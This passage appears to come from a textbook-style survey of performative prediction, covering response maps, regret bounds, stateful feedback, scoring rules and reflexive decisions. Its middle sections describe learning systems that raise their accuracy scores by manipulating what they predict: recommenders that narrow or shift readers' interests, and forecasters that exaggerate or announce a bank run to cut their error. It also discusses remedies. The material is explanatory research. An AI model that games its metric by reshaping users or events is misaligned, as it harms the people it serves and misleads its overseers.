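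Old records are a poor substitute for a trial. If the seller has always brought 20 units, she may have hundreds of records of a price near 9 and none for 60 units. Records in which the quantity varies can be worse. Suppose a previous seller knew each morning whether many buyers were in town. On busy days the price started at 11, and she brought 40 units and got 9. On quiet days it started at 9, and she brought 20 and got 8. From her records, each extra unit appears to raise the price by 0.05, when it actually lowered it by 0.05, because the records mix the effect of her quantity with her reason for choosing it. Choosing quantities at random for a few weeks would separate the two.

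As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, an agent can do without a trial only if she already knows the response map, or knows it well enough to simulate it. Otherwise she has to act to learn it, and the methods for doing this differ mainly in how much they assume about the response beforehand.

### Estimating the map first

The seller estimated her response map and then chose the best quantity as if the estimate were exact. Miller and colleagues propose the same two steps for performative prediction. They analyse the method for *location families*, in which a model shifts every data point by an amount linear in θ and doesn't change the random part. The seller's price fits this form because her quantity shifts it by −0.05q regardless of that week's random variation. They prove that, in such cases, the two-step method needs much less data than a general search, which only compares the results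 of different options without using the form of the response.

The second step is easier if the performative risk is convex. A sensitivity below γ/(2β), the threshold mentioned earlier, ensures this under a condition that Miller and colleagues call *mixture dominance*. If one model lies halfway between two others, the data it gives rise to must be no harder for any fixed model to predict than an even mixture of the data from the other two, and likewise for other proportions. The performative risk then has a curvature of at least γ − 2εβ. For the bus company, with γ and β at 1 and ε at 0.75, this bound is −0.5, which equals the actual curvature of its risk. That negative curvature is why cutting the service led it away from the best choice.

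The expected loss can stay convex in the model's parameters θ even when feedback is strong. In one example from the literature, forecasting a wide election margin keeps some voters at home, which shifts the real margin by an amount linear in θ. If the forecast is also linear in θ, so is its error, and the squared error is therefore convex however strongly voters react.

The main danger is assuming the wrong form. Suppose the price is really 9 for any quantity up to 40, and falls by 0.1 for each unit after that. The seller's trials at 20 and 60 give the same prices as before, so she draws the same line and brings 30 units. She gets 760, but 40 units would have given her 780. She receives a price of 9 instead of the 8.50 she predicted, which warns her that the line may be wrong. Using an estimated map therefore also tests it, but only at the quantity she has chosen.

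Modelling why people respond can also limit what has to be learned. Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, consider cases like job applicants who rewrite their CVs to get through a screening system. They assume that the system changes the data only through a finite set of actions open to the applicants, and use a model from labour economics of how people choose such actions. This gives an employer some basis for predicting the response to a rule she has never used, as long as the model of the applicants is roughly right.

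### Exploring with weaker assumptions

An agent who can't trust any particular formula faces something like a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. A gambler has several machines with unknown odds and learns about a machine only by playing it. Researchers measure how well he does by his *regret*, the total amount by which his results fall short of what the best machine would have given him. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, apply the idea to a sequence of T deployed models:

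Reg(T) = Σₜ ( E[PR(θₜ)] − min over θ of PR(θ) )

The seller's two trials, for example, had a regret of 50.

Jagadeesan and her co-authors noticed that someone who deploys a model learns more than the gambler, who sees only his winnings. The deployer sees the data and knows the loss function, so she can calculate how any other model would have done on the same data. The only thing she doesn't know is how deploying the other model would have changed the data. If the sensitivity is at most ε, and moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then the performative risk of an untried model θ′ is within Lε‖θ − θ′‖ of its average loss on the data from the deployed model θ.

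The seller can reason the same way without assuming a straight line. Suppose she knows only that each extra unit lowers the price by between 0 and 0.1. She has tried 20 and 60 units, and her best total so far is 740. With fewer than 20 units, the price could rise by at most 0.1 for each unit she leaves at home, which is never enough to beat 740. With more than 60, the price would be at most 7 and her total at most 700. So she can rule out both ranges without testing them. Between 20 and 60, the highest possible total is at 40 units, because the price there might still be 9.

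If she always tries the quantity that would be best if the market were as favourable as her knowledge allows, her search runs as follows:

| Quantities tried | Most promising untried quantity | Most she could get there |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 60 | 40 | 780 |
| 20, 60, 40 | 30 | 760 |
| 20, 60, 40, 30 | 35 | 752.50 |

She reaches 30 units on her fourth trial, with a total regret of 55. She can't be sure 30 is the best quantity, but she knows no other quantity can beat its 745 by more than 7.50. She has also avoided trying 100 units, which would have cost her 245.

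Jagadeesan and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm and prove that, leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret grows no faster than

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

Here d is roughly the number of dimensions in which the nearly optimal models are spread out. When there is no feedback, ε is 0 and only the √T term remains. The algorithm also ends up close to a performative optimum, even if the performative risk is not convex.

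With feedback, the guarantee weakens quickly as d rises. The second term, averaged over the deployments, shrinks like 1/T^(1/(d+2)). Halving it takes 8 times as many deployments if d is 1, and 4,096 times as many if d is 10. A search engine might manage that many, but a school system that waits five years for its results could not. A better guarantee requires more knowledge of the response. For location families, Jagadeesan and colleagues reduce the regret to order √T, again without assuming convexity.

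### How often to deploy

A bank can revise its model after every repayment without using the new version on applicants. Applicants react only to the version in use, so the bank has to decide how often to release a new one. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two policies. In *greedy deployment*, the bank adjusts the model slightly after each new data point and releases it immediately. In *lazy deployment*, it makes many of these adjustments between releases.

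Both policies converge to the stable point under much the same conditions as ordinary retraining. After k releases, the greedy policy's error is at most proportional to 1/k. The lazy policy can do better per release if the bank collects more data before each successive release. To keep its error at most proportional to 1/k², the amount of data must grow roughly as k to the power 2.2, or about 4.6 times for each doubling of k. Neither result needs the exponentially large samples of the older proof. In experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when feedback was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong.

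Neither policy searches for the optimum, and the bus company would close down under both. They are good enough when the stable point happens to be optimal, as in an example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues. With illustrative numbers, a trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain adds 12, and each forecast minute above 30 deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by half a minute. If the app forecasts 42 minutes in the rain, the trip takes 36. It retrains and forecasts 36, and then the trip takes 39. The forecasts approach 38, at which point they are correct. The forecast changes how long the trip takes but not how unpredictable it is, so no other forecast has a smaller average error and the app doesn't need to explore.

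Who leads can also depend on how often each side adjusts, because the slower side can gain the leader's advantage. In the market with two sellers, one can do this without any commitment by changing her quantity, q, once a year while her rival adjusts every week. Within a few weeks of each change, the rival will have settled on 30 − q/2 units. The slow seller's yearly results therefore already include the rival's reaction, and if she compares them at different quantities, she will find that 30 units is best.

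In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), Tijana Zrnic, Eric Mazumdar and colleagues proved that a bank, usually the leader in models of strategic classification, becomes the follower if it updates its rule faster than applicants can adapt to it, and that in some standard settings both sides prefer this. Calling one side the leader in a Stackelberg model is therefore a testable assumption about how quickly each side adapts.

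### When the environment remembers

All these methods rely on the same act getting the same response whenever the agent tries it. Customers don't respond that way if their cupboards are still full from an earlier purchase. Suppose the price in the local market is 10 − 0.05q − 0.025r, where r is the quantity the seller brought last week. She leaves an idle week before each trial so that one doesn't affect the next. From these trials she estimates a slope of exactly 0.05, and she settles on 30 units a week.

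In the first week she gets 745, as she expected. From the second week on, the price is 7.75 and she gets 722.50. If she brought 20 units every week, the price would be 8.50 and she would get 730, the most she can get by selling the same quantity every week. Her trials accurately measured the effect of a single week's sales, but she needed to know the effect of selling every week.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) added memory to the theory in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*. The distribution of data in round t now depends on the previous distribution as well as the model, which Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, write as

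dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁, θₜ)

This covers cases in which some groups of applicants take longer than others to adapt to a new rule. The transition map Tr is fixed, so an agent who knew it could treat the current distribution as a state and plan with Bellman's equation, as the fishing village did with its stock. If she doesn't know it, each trial takes longer because she has to wait for the response to settle.

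The rules of transition may depend on the agent's plan. A delivery firm can treat its route planning as a Markov decision process, with travel times estimated from experience. But if other drivers learn which streets its vans use and avoid them, travel times depend on the firm's whole policy, not only on where a van is and which way it turns. Debmalya Mandal, Stelios Triantafyllou and Goran Radanovic (2023) study this problem in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is learning which acts to take from the rewards that follow them. They show that an agent who repeatedly works out the best policy for the environment her last policy produced will converge to a stable policy if the environment doesn't react too strongly and she adds a penalty that keeps her from changing course abruptly. As with ordinary retraining, the stable policy need not be a good one.

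Some guarantees don't require the agent to learn the response. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for forecasting yes-or-no events when an opponent may choose each outcome knowing all the earlier forecasts and outcomes. For a suitable collection of statistical tests chosen beforehand, the algorithm's average error on each test after T forecasts is at most a constant divided by √T. One test might be whether, among the people in some group who received a forecast of about 70%, the event happened about 70% of the time. The guarantee covers only the agreement between forecasts and outcomes. A school's forecasts of which pupils will graduate could pass every test, and the school would still not know whether different forecasts would have led more pupils to graduate.

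### Changing people and learning about them

Institutions often test a model on a small group before using it on everyone. For example, a navigation company might test new routes on drivers in San Francisco before offering them to the whole Bay Area. In ordinary statistics, a large random sample resembles its population. That resemblance weakens after the sampled drivers react to the forecasts, and the rest of the population may react differently when they receive them.

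Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how far a model's performance can deteriorate in this step, based on the sample size n and on m, the largest number of people in the sample whose data change in any one round because of the predictions. One part of the limit comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as n grows. Another part grows with the response rate, m/n. If the institution retrains the model repeatedly on the same reacting sample, this part can also grow with every round, exponentially if the feedback is strong. In the worst case, the sample misleads the institution because people in it behave as predicted while the rest of the population does the opposite, as if the San Francisco drivers all did what the app expects and no other drivers did.

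They illustrate the theory with German labour-market records. Job centres can use predictions of who will stay unemployed to decide who gets training, and the training, if it works, makes those predictions false. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days, a response rate of 3%. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's logistic loss on the wider population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.30, of which 0.01 comes from sampling and 0.29 from the response. This limit is loose even though the response rate is low, since giving every person a 50% chance results in a loss of 0.69.

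In a second exercise, with 41,585 people, Rodemann and colleagues simulated training between 1% and 50% of the group, starting with those at the highest risk, and assumed that everyone trained found work. The more people the job centre trained, the weaker the guarantee became. They call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They prove that the guarantee weakens, but the model's actual errors need not grow. The records also don't include any real predictions, so the exercise can't show how people reacted to one.

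This trade-off is consistent with the seller's experience. She learned more by disturbing the market more because she wanted to know how the price responds. The job centre also wants to know what would happen to people without training, and each person it trains is one fewer from whom it can learn this. Its altered records are still evidence of how people respond, and Rodemann and colleagues recommend using both kinds of information. An institution gets the strongest guarantee if it takes the model it fitted before anyone had reacted, and uses the later rounds to estimate how many people will react when it releases that model to everyone.

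### When changing the data pays

A learner scored on accuracy can also improve its score by making the data easier to predict, as the coin's forecaster could. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a news site that judges its article recommendation system by how well it predicts clicks. The system could get better at predicting what readers want, or it could drive away the readers whose tastes are hard to predict. Either would raise its score, but its designers want only the first.

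They built small tests to find out when a learning algorithm takes advantage of this. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction in any single round is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number is exactly zero in the next round. A learner that does this every round accepts an extra squared error of about 0.25 on one number to remove all the error on the other.

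In another test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. The designers set the learner's discount factor to zero so that it considers only the present reward. It should therefore always defect, and if it cooperates, it is accepting a loss now for a better situation later.

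Standard algorithms almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many learners run in parallel and, at regular intervals, copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. The reward and discount factor stayed the same, but the learners now often cooperated, especially when there were many of them and the intervals were short. Selection favours learners that are doing well when they are compared, and a learner that has been cooperating is in a better position than one that has been defecting.

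The same thing can happen without any selection. A simple method called Q-learning estimates the average reward for each move and usually picks the move with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it tends to repeat its moves, most of its experience of each move comes from rounds in which it had made the same move the round before. Its averages therefore estimate the reward *given* each move, as Jeffrey's formula does, so its estimate for cooperating includes the benefits of having cooperated in the previous round.

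Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner improves its surroundings, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. In the small tests, swapping reduced cooperation nearly to its normal level, although the rate still reached 20% at times with ten learners and the shortest interval.

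The remedy did not work well on a simulated news site, where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the site less. The readership usually narrowed to one type within a few hundred steps. Population-based training made predictions more accurate sooner, but also changed the readers faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%. The simulation made readers change whatever the algorithm did, so it shows that the choice of algorithm can speed up such changes, but not how large they would be on a real site.

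*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) supports part of this with a later simulation, in which an ordinary Q-learning algorithm learned to recommend media in a way that shifted users' preferences. The users were again simulated, so the result still shows only what such algorithms can learn to do.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the incentive from the objective. The designer chooses a default action, such as showing articles in order of date. She then scores each recommendation by the clicks it would get if readers' interests had developed as they would under the default. The score leaves out any change the system makes to readers' interests, so the system gains nothing by changing them. In effect, it treats those interests as unaffected by its actions, as the price-taking seller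 treated the price. That was a mistake for the seller, who wanted the highest total, but the designer is willing to give up some clicks.

Under this method, the system may still change readers' interests as a side effect, so the method is safe only if accidental changes are mostly harmless. Experiments can't generally show how much of a recommendation's success came through changed interests, except for effects that occur within one step. The designer needs a causal model of her readers to calculate the score, so she has to know a good deal about their response to make the system ignore it.

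## Can a public forecast be right if people act on it?

A public forecast changes people because they read it, whereas the news site's system could change its readers without telling them anything. Suppose a ministry announces that wheat will be expensive next year. Farmers sow more, and wheat is cheap at harvest. If the ministry allows for this and announces a low price instead, farmers sow less and wheat is expensive. Oskar Morgenstern, later von Neumann's co-author, argued in his 1928 thesis, *Wirtschaftsprognose*, that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because they can defeat themselves.

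The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). If enough depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, although it would have survived without the rumour. Anyone who judged the rumour only by the outcome would conclude that the people who started it knew a lot about the bank's finances.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (in *The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon (in a paper on election forecasts) replied to the pessimists, arguing that a forecaster can allow for people's reaction and still be right. They proved that correct forecasts exist but did not address how to find them efficiently, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

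### Forecasts that are right once published

Let R(p) be the probability of an event if the forecaster publicly gives it probability p. R is a response map for forecasts, and a forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Suppose that

R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

Repeated correction would work here, as it did for the coin. Starting from 0.2, the forecasts would go to 0.3, then to 0.35, and approach 0.4. But the forecaster can avoid publishing the wrong forecasts by solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p beforehand and publishing the solution, 0.4.

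The argument works for any continuous R, meaning one without jumps. The gap R(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive at p = 1. The gap must therefore be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and forecasting that p is correct. Mathematicians call such a p a *fixed point* of R. When a forecast consists of several numbers, such as the vote shares of five parties, a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer gives the same result. Simon used it to argue that a pollster can publish a correct election forecast even if some voters respond by switching to the leader and others by switching to the underdog.

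A correct forecast can exist even when repeated correction never reaches it. If R(p) = 1 − p, the correct forecast is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.3 and keeps correcting will alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

This argument requires R to be continuous, however. The app that forecast traffic jams could never be right because every driver switched at one half. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 0.5. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. R is therefore 1 for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0 for higher ones. The gap between R and the forecast jumps from 0.5 to about −0.5 without passing through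 zero, so every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5.

There can also be too many correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, whose depositors react according to

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if the newspaper published it, so the newspaper can't choose between them on accuracy. The bank's depositors would much prefer the 10% forecast.

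### Does the theorem prove too much?

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon had no right to use continuous variables, because votes come in whole numbers and Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to a function that moves in steps. Aubert also thought that mathematics alone can't establish what is possible in society, and that the proof was unnecessary because we already know from experience that public election forecasts sometimes come true. The astronomer John Barrow later repeated the objection about steps in a book, and a reviewer, Steven Durlauf, replied that it completely missed the point. Barrow (1998) insisted in *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education*, that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

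Simon replied to his critics in 1982 and took up the question again in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). One answer to the objection about steps is to accept a small error. Suppose 1,000 people vote, the forecaster announces how many votes a candidate will get, and raising the announcement by one vote never changes the result by more than five. The result minus the announcement is at least zero when she announces 0, at most zero when she announces 1,000, and changes by at most six at each step. It must therefore reach zero or change sign between two neighbouring announcements, so at least one announcement is within three votes of the result it produces.

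This answer works for a large electorate whose members react at different points, but not for the outbreak, where one committee acts on one threshold and the error is at least half. Aubert's objection is therefore strongest when a few people decide the outcome, or when many people respond to the same threshold.

His other complaint is partly right. The theorem shows what follows if people react smoothly, but only observation can show whether they do. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) makes a related criticism, that the real burden of Simon's proof is "protosociological" rather than mathematical. But the proof isn't redundant, because a successful forecast might have been lucky, or people might have ignored it. The theorem explains how a forecast can be right even though people read it and changed their plans.

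### Forecasts that pass chosen tests

To find a fixed point by solving an equation, the forecaster has to know R. Perdomo shows how to do without this knowledge, and without continuity, by asking for something weaker than a correct number in every case. The forecasts have to pass a chosen collection of calibration tests. If x is what the forecaster knows about a case, p is her forecast and y is 1 or 0 depending on whether the event happens, then each test is a function c, and she passes if

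|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

If a test gives every case a weight of 1, the forecaster passes when her average forecast is close to the actual frequency. This is the only requirement in the 1954 papers.

The method starts with a run of practice rounds. Before each forecast, an algorithm weights its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar people and similar forecasts. It then looks for a forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out. If, by this weighting, its forecasts have been too low throughout the range, it forecasts 1, and if they have been too high, it forecasts 0. No outcome can then reinforce its past errors. After n rounds the algorithm has used n forecasting rules, and it picks one of them at random for each new person.

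With 100 tests whose weights lie between −1 and 1, Perdomo's bound guarantees with 95% confidence that every test is off by at most about 0.21 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.021 after a million. A search engine could easily run that many rounds, but an election forecaster couldn't. The guarantee also requires people to respond to the same forecast in the same way throughout, though the forecaster can run the algorithm without knowing what that response is.

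A small example shows both why randomness helps and what it can't do. Suppose that

R(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p > 0.5

Any single forecast is wrong by one percentage point. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and 50.1% is right on average, because her errors in opposite directions cancel out. She also comes very close to passing any test whose weights change smoothly with the forecast, since those weights are almost the same at 50% and 50.1%.

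She would fail a test with a sharp boundary at 50%, because the event happens 51% of the time when she says exactly 50%. No randomising could let her pass both a test for forecasts up to 50% and another for forecasts above it, because all her errors within each group have the same sign. Dwork and colleagues' online algorithm covers tests with sharp boundaries, but for the same reason it can't pass them all if the outcome can depend on the particular forecast drawn.

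The more serious weakness is that these forecasts are almost uninformative. The forecaster says about 50% every time and the event happens about half the time, so her forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Her average squared error is 0.25, the worst that any fixed forecast could produce here. If she always said 0, the event would happen only 1% of the time and her error would be 0.01. Perdomo proves that passing suitable tests leads to a stable point. As in the bus company example, a stable point can be the worst choice available.

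### What a reward for accuracy rewards

The forecaster who says 0 gets a low error by changing the event as well as by predicting it. This is a problem for anyone who pays forecasters by results. The usual way to pay them is with a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster expects the best score if she reports what she believes. Squared error is an example. If an event has a fixed probability q, the expected squared error of a forecast p is

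q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p equals q. Now replace q with the earlier R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The expected error becomes

(0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.5p)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

and this is smallest at p = 0, although the event then happens 20% of the time. The correct forecast of 40% scores worse. Boeken and colleagues divide the squared error into two parts, which show why:

| Forecast | True chance | Error from the event's own uncertainty | Error from a wrong forecast | Total |
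|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Forecasting 0 adds a penalty of 0.04 for being wrong, but it reduces the penalty from the event's own uncertainty by 0.08. The coin's forecaster gained from exaggerating in much the same way.

The bank run is more worrying. If the newspaper publishes the correct forecast, a 10% chance of a run, its expected squared error is 0.09. If it announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run rises to 94.6% and its expected squared error falls to 0.054, the lowest possible. A newspaper that cared only about minimising this error would therefore announce a certain run, and would probably ruin the bank.

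Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem arises with every strictly proper scoring rule (one for which the honest report is the only best one), not just squared error. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction for which that probability is the only correct forecast but another forecast scores better. This can happen even when changing the forecast changes the actual probability by a smaller amount, so that repeated correction would reach the correct forecast. They also show that if a smooth reaction is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never both correct and strictly between 0 and 1.

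The error is limited if the forecaster has little influence. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most half the slope of R. In the example above, the slope is 0.5, so the limit is 25 percentage points, and the actual error is 20. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random reactions with five possible outcomes each. The best-scoring forecasts were on average a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, which is about the error from moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

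A different scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes when there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, but the penalty for a given mistake must then vary enormously with the probability. To keep the error below one percentage point when R has a slope of 0.5, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct penalises a small mistake near a probability of two-thirds about 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar defect. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can eliminate the error, and the smallest error bound such a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small.

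### Other ways to pay a forecaster

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest ordinary retraining as one remedy. If retraining settles on a forecast, that forecast is correct. The forecaster never compares forecasts by the events they would cause. A prediction market can work similarly if each trader is too small to move the price much. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation.

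A forecaster can instead say what would happen under each action people might take in response. In the outbreak example, she can say that a large outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements remain true whatever the policy makers do, because her forecast affects the outbreak only through their decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which things can influence which others, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision it is conditioned on.

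The forecaster may still have a reason to lie. Suppose a charity can run one of two campaigns and asks her how likely each is to succeed. The first has a 50% chance and the second 25%. If she is honest, the charity runs the first and her expected squared error is 0.25. If she says the first has only a 20% chance, the charity runs the second, which is easier to predict, and her expected squared error is about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the charity never runs the first campaign. Boeken and colleagues adapt these figures from work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. They prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents such lying in general if all one knows is that the forecasts affect outcomes only through the decision.

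The charity could instead pay her in proportion to how well its campaign does. Her expected pay is then highest when the charity's expected utility is highest, so she has no reason to steer it towards the worse campaign. This works only if the charity can quantify its results, and it doesn't give her a strict reason to state the exact probability. Boeken and colleagues show that a small added reward for accuracy can give her that reason, provided it is too small to make her prefer the worse campaign.

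*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids the need for a utility scale by having the charity hire two forecasters and pay each according to how much more accurate she is than the other. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the charity towards a campaign that is easier to predict, because it is easier for her rival too. The charity judges each campaign by the more favourable of the two forecasts. Suppose the true probability for the first campaign is 50%, and one forecaster says 20% while the other says 50%. The charity still runs the first campaign, and the liar's expected squared error is 0.34 against her rival's 0.25. Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the charity chooses the best campaign and both forecasters are honest about it. The main proof makes the strong assumption that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which the charity hires them to find out.

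Boeken and colleagues' other remedy is to penalise only the error that comes from a wrong forecast. In the table above, that would make 40% the best forecast, since its penalty is zero. The person paying doesn't know the true chance, but can estimate the penalty from n repetitions as

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

where p̂ is how often the event happened. The second term removes the part of the difference that is due to chance. The estimate is right on average even with only two repetitions, but it can't be made with one, so it is no help with a single election.

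### Songs, elections and option prices

Experiments are the clearest evidence of how strongly people react to a forecast. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts set up an online music market where 12,207 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands, see how often others had downloaded each song, and download the ones they liked. After real counts had built up, the researchers reversed them for some later participants, giving the most popular song the count of the least popular and so on.

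For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the chart as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall when the chart was false. A chart shows past popularity, but people can treat it as a forecast of what they will like, and in this market it influenced their choices without fully determining them. The songs were free and the bands unknown, so listeners had little other information and risked little by choosing badly.

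Research by Pons and Tricaud on 22,557 French parliamentary and local elections, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that published rankings of candidates influence strategic decisions and draw voters towards the leader. A published probability of winning may have a different effect.

*Projecting Confidence* (2020), by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, examines how people respond to election forecasts stated as probabilities. A small lead can look overwhelming in this form. If a candidate's expected share of the vote is 52%, with a standard error of two points, her chance of winning is about 84%. In the paper's experiments, people who saw the chance of winning became more certain of the result than people who saw the expected share, and many confused the two. Probability forecasts also reduced turnout in a game where voting cost money. In survey data, people who had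 expected a decisive result in the 2016 American presidential election were less likely to report voting. This is weaker evidence, because people who care less about politics may be both more confident and less likely to vote. The experiments show that a forecast can discourage voting, but a game can't show how many votes a real candidate would lose.

The best-known historical case concerns options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing options, and an options exchange opened in Chicago the same year. In *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003), Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo used interviews and price records to trace how option prices, which at first differed considerably from the formula, came to match it closely.

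MacKenzie and Millo argue that using the formula helped to make it true. Traders carried sheets of prices calculated from it, bought options that were selling for less than those prices and sold options that were selling for more, which moved market prices towards the formula. A rival explanation is that the formula was a good theory of a market that was still developing. It assumes that people can trade and borrow cheaply, and as trading and borrowing became cheaper, prices might have approached the formula even if nobody had used it. There was no second exchange where traders had never heard of the formula, so nobody can make the comparison that Salganik and Watts made with their charts.

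After the stock market crash of October 1987, option prices stopped matching the formula. Options that protect their owners against a large fall became more expensive than the formula implies, and stayed so. This counts against the idea that using the formula was enough to keep it true. It doesn't settle why the formula fit earlier, because traders who had just lived through a crash had good reason to think large falls more likely than the formula allows. Whatever the reason for the earlier fit, traders no longer responded to the formula as they had before, and a price that was a fixed point of their old response need not be a fixed point of the new one.

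## What if deciding changes which option is best?

Traders change their minds after a crash, but a person can also change her mind just by deliberating. In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him to expect a visit the next day. The man flees to Aleppo overnight. Death finds him there and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

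Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned the story into a decision problem in 1978. In their version, Death works from an appointment book that lists a city for each person, based on highly reliable predictions made weeks earlier. A person dies if she is in her listed city and otherwise survives.

Suppose a traveller must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow. The book is right 90% of the time whichever city people choose, and surviving is worth 10 to her and dying 0. Let x be her *credence*, or degree of belief, that she will go to Aleppo. Her credence that Death will be there is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), which is 0.1 + 0.8x. She survives in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo, and the other way round, so

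EU(stay) = 10(0.1 + 0.8x) = 1 + 8x

EU(go) = 10(0.9 − 0.8x) = 9 − 8x

| Credence that she will go | Credence that Death is in Aleppo | Staying | Going | Going, if the journey costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.4375 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

If she expects to stay, going looks much better, and if she expects to go, staying looks much better. The two options look equally good only when x is 0.5, or 0.4375 if the journey costs 1. This is a *reflexive decision problem*, meaning that leaning towards an option changes how good it looks.

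The traveller can't alter the book, so the independence condition holds. She also knows what will happen in each city for each possible entry, so her response map is fixed and known, and both expected utilities have a definite value at every x. But unlike the farmer, who learns nothing about the rain by deciding to sow wheat, she learns a good deal about the book's entry by deciding to go to Aleppo. The option that was best when she compared her options may therefore no longer be best once she has chosen it.

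Death in Damascus is self-frustrating, because leaning towards either option makes it look worse, but some problems are self-reinforcing, so that leaning towards an option makes it look better. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes a Nice Demon who has correctly predicted which of two acts a person will choose. The predicted act yields 1 if it is the first and 2 if it is the second, and the other act yields nothing. If p is her credence that she will choose the first act, the causal formula values the two acts at p and 2(1 − p). At p = 0.9 they are worth 0.9 and 0.2, so she becomes more confident that she will choose the first act, chooses it and gets 1. If she had started with p below 2/3, the same reasoning would have led her to the second act and a payoff of 2. Retraining similarly led the bus company to a stable point that was far from its best choice.

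### Choosing what one can ratify

Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1983 that people should make only *ratifiable* decisions. An act is ratifiable if it is still the best option on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. Skyrms writes this as

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B

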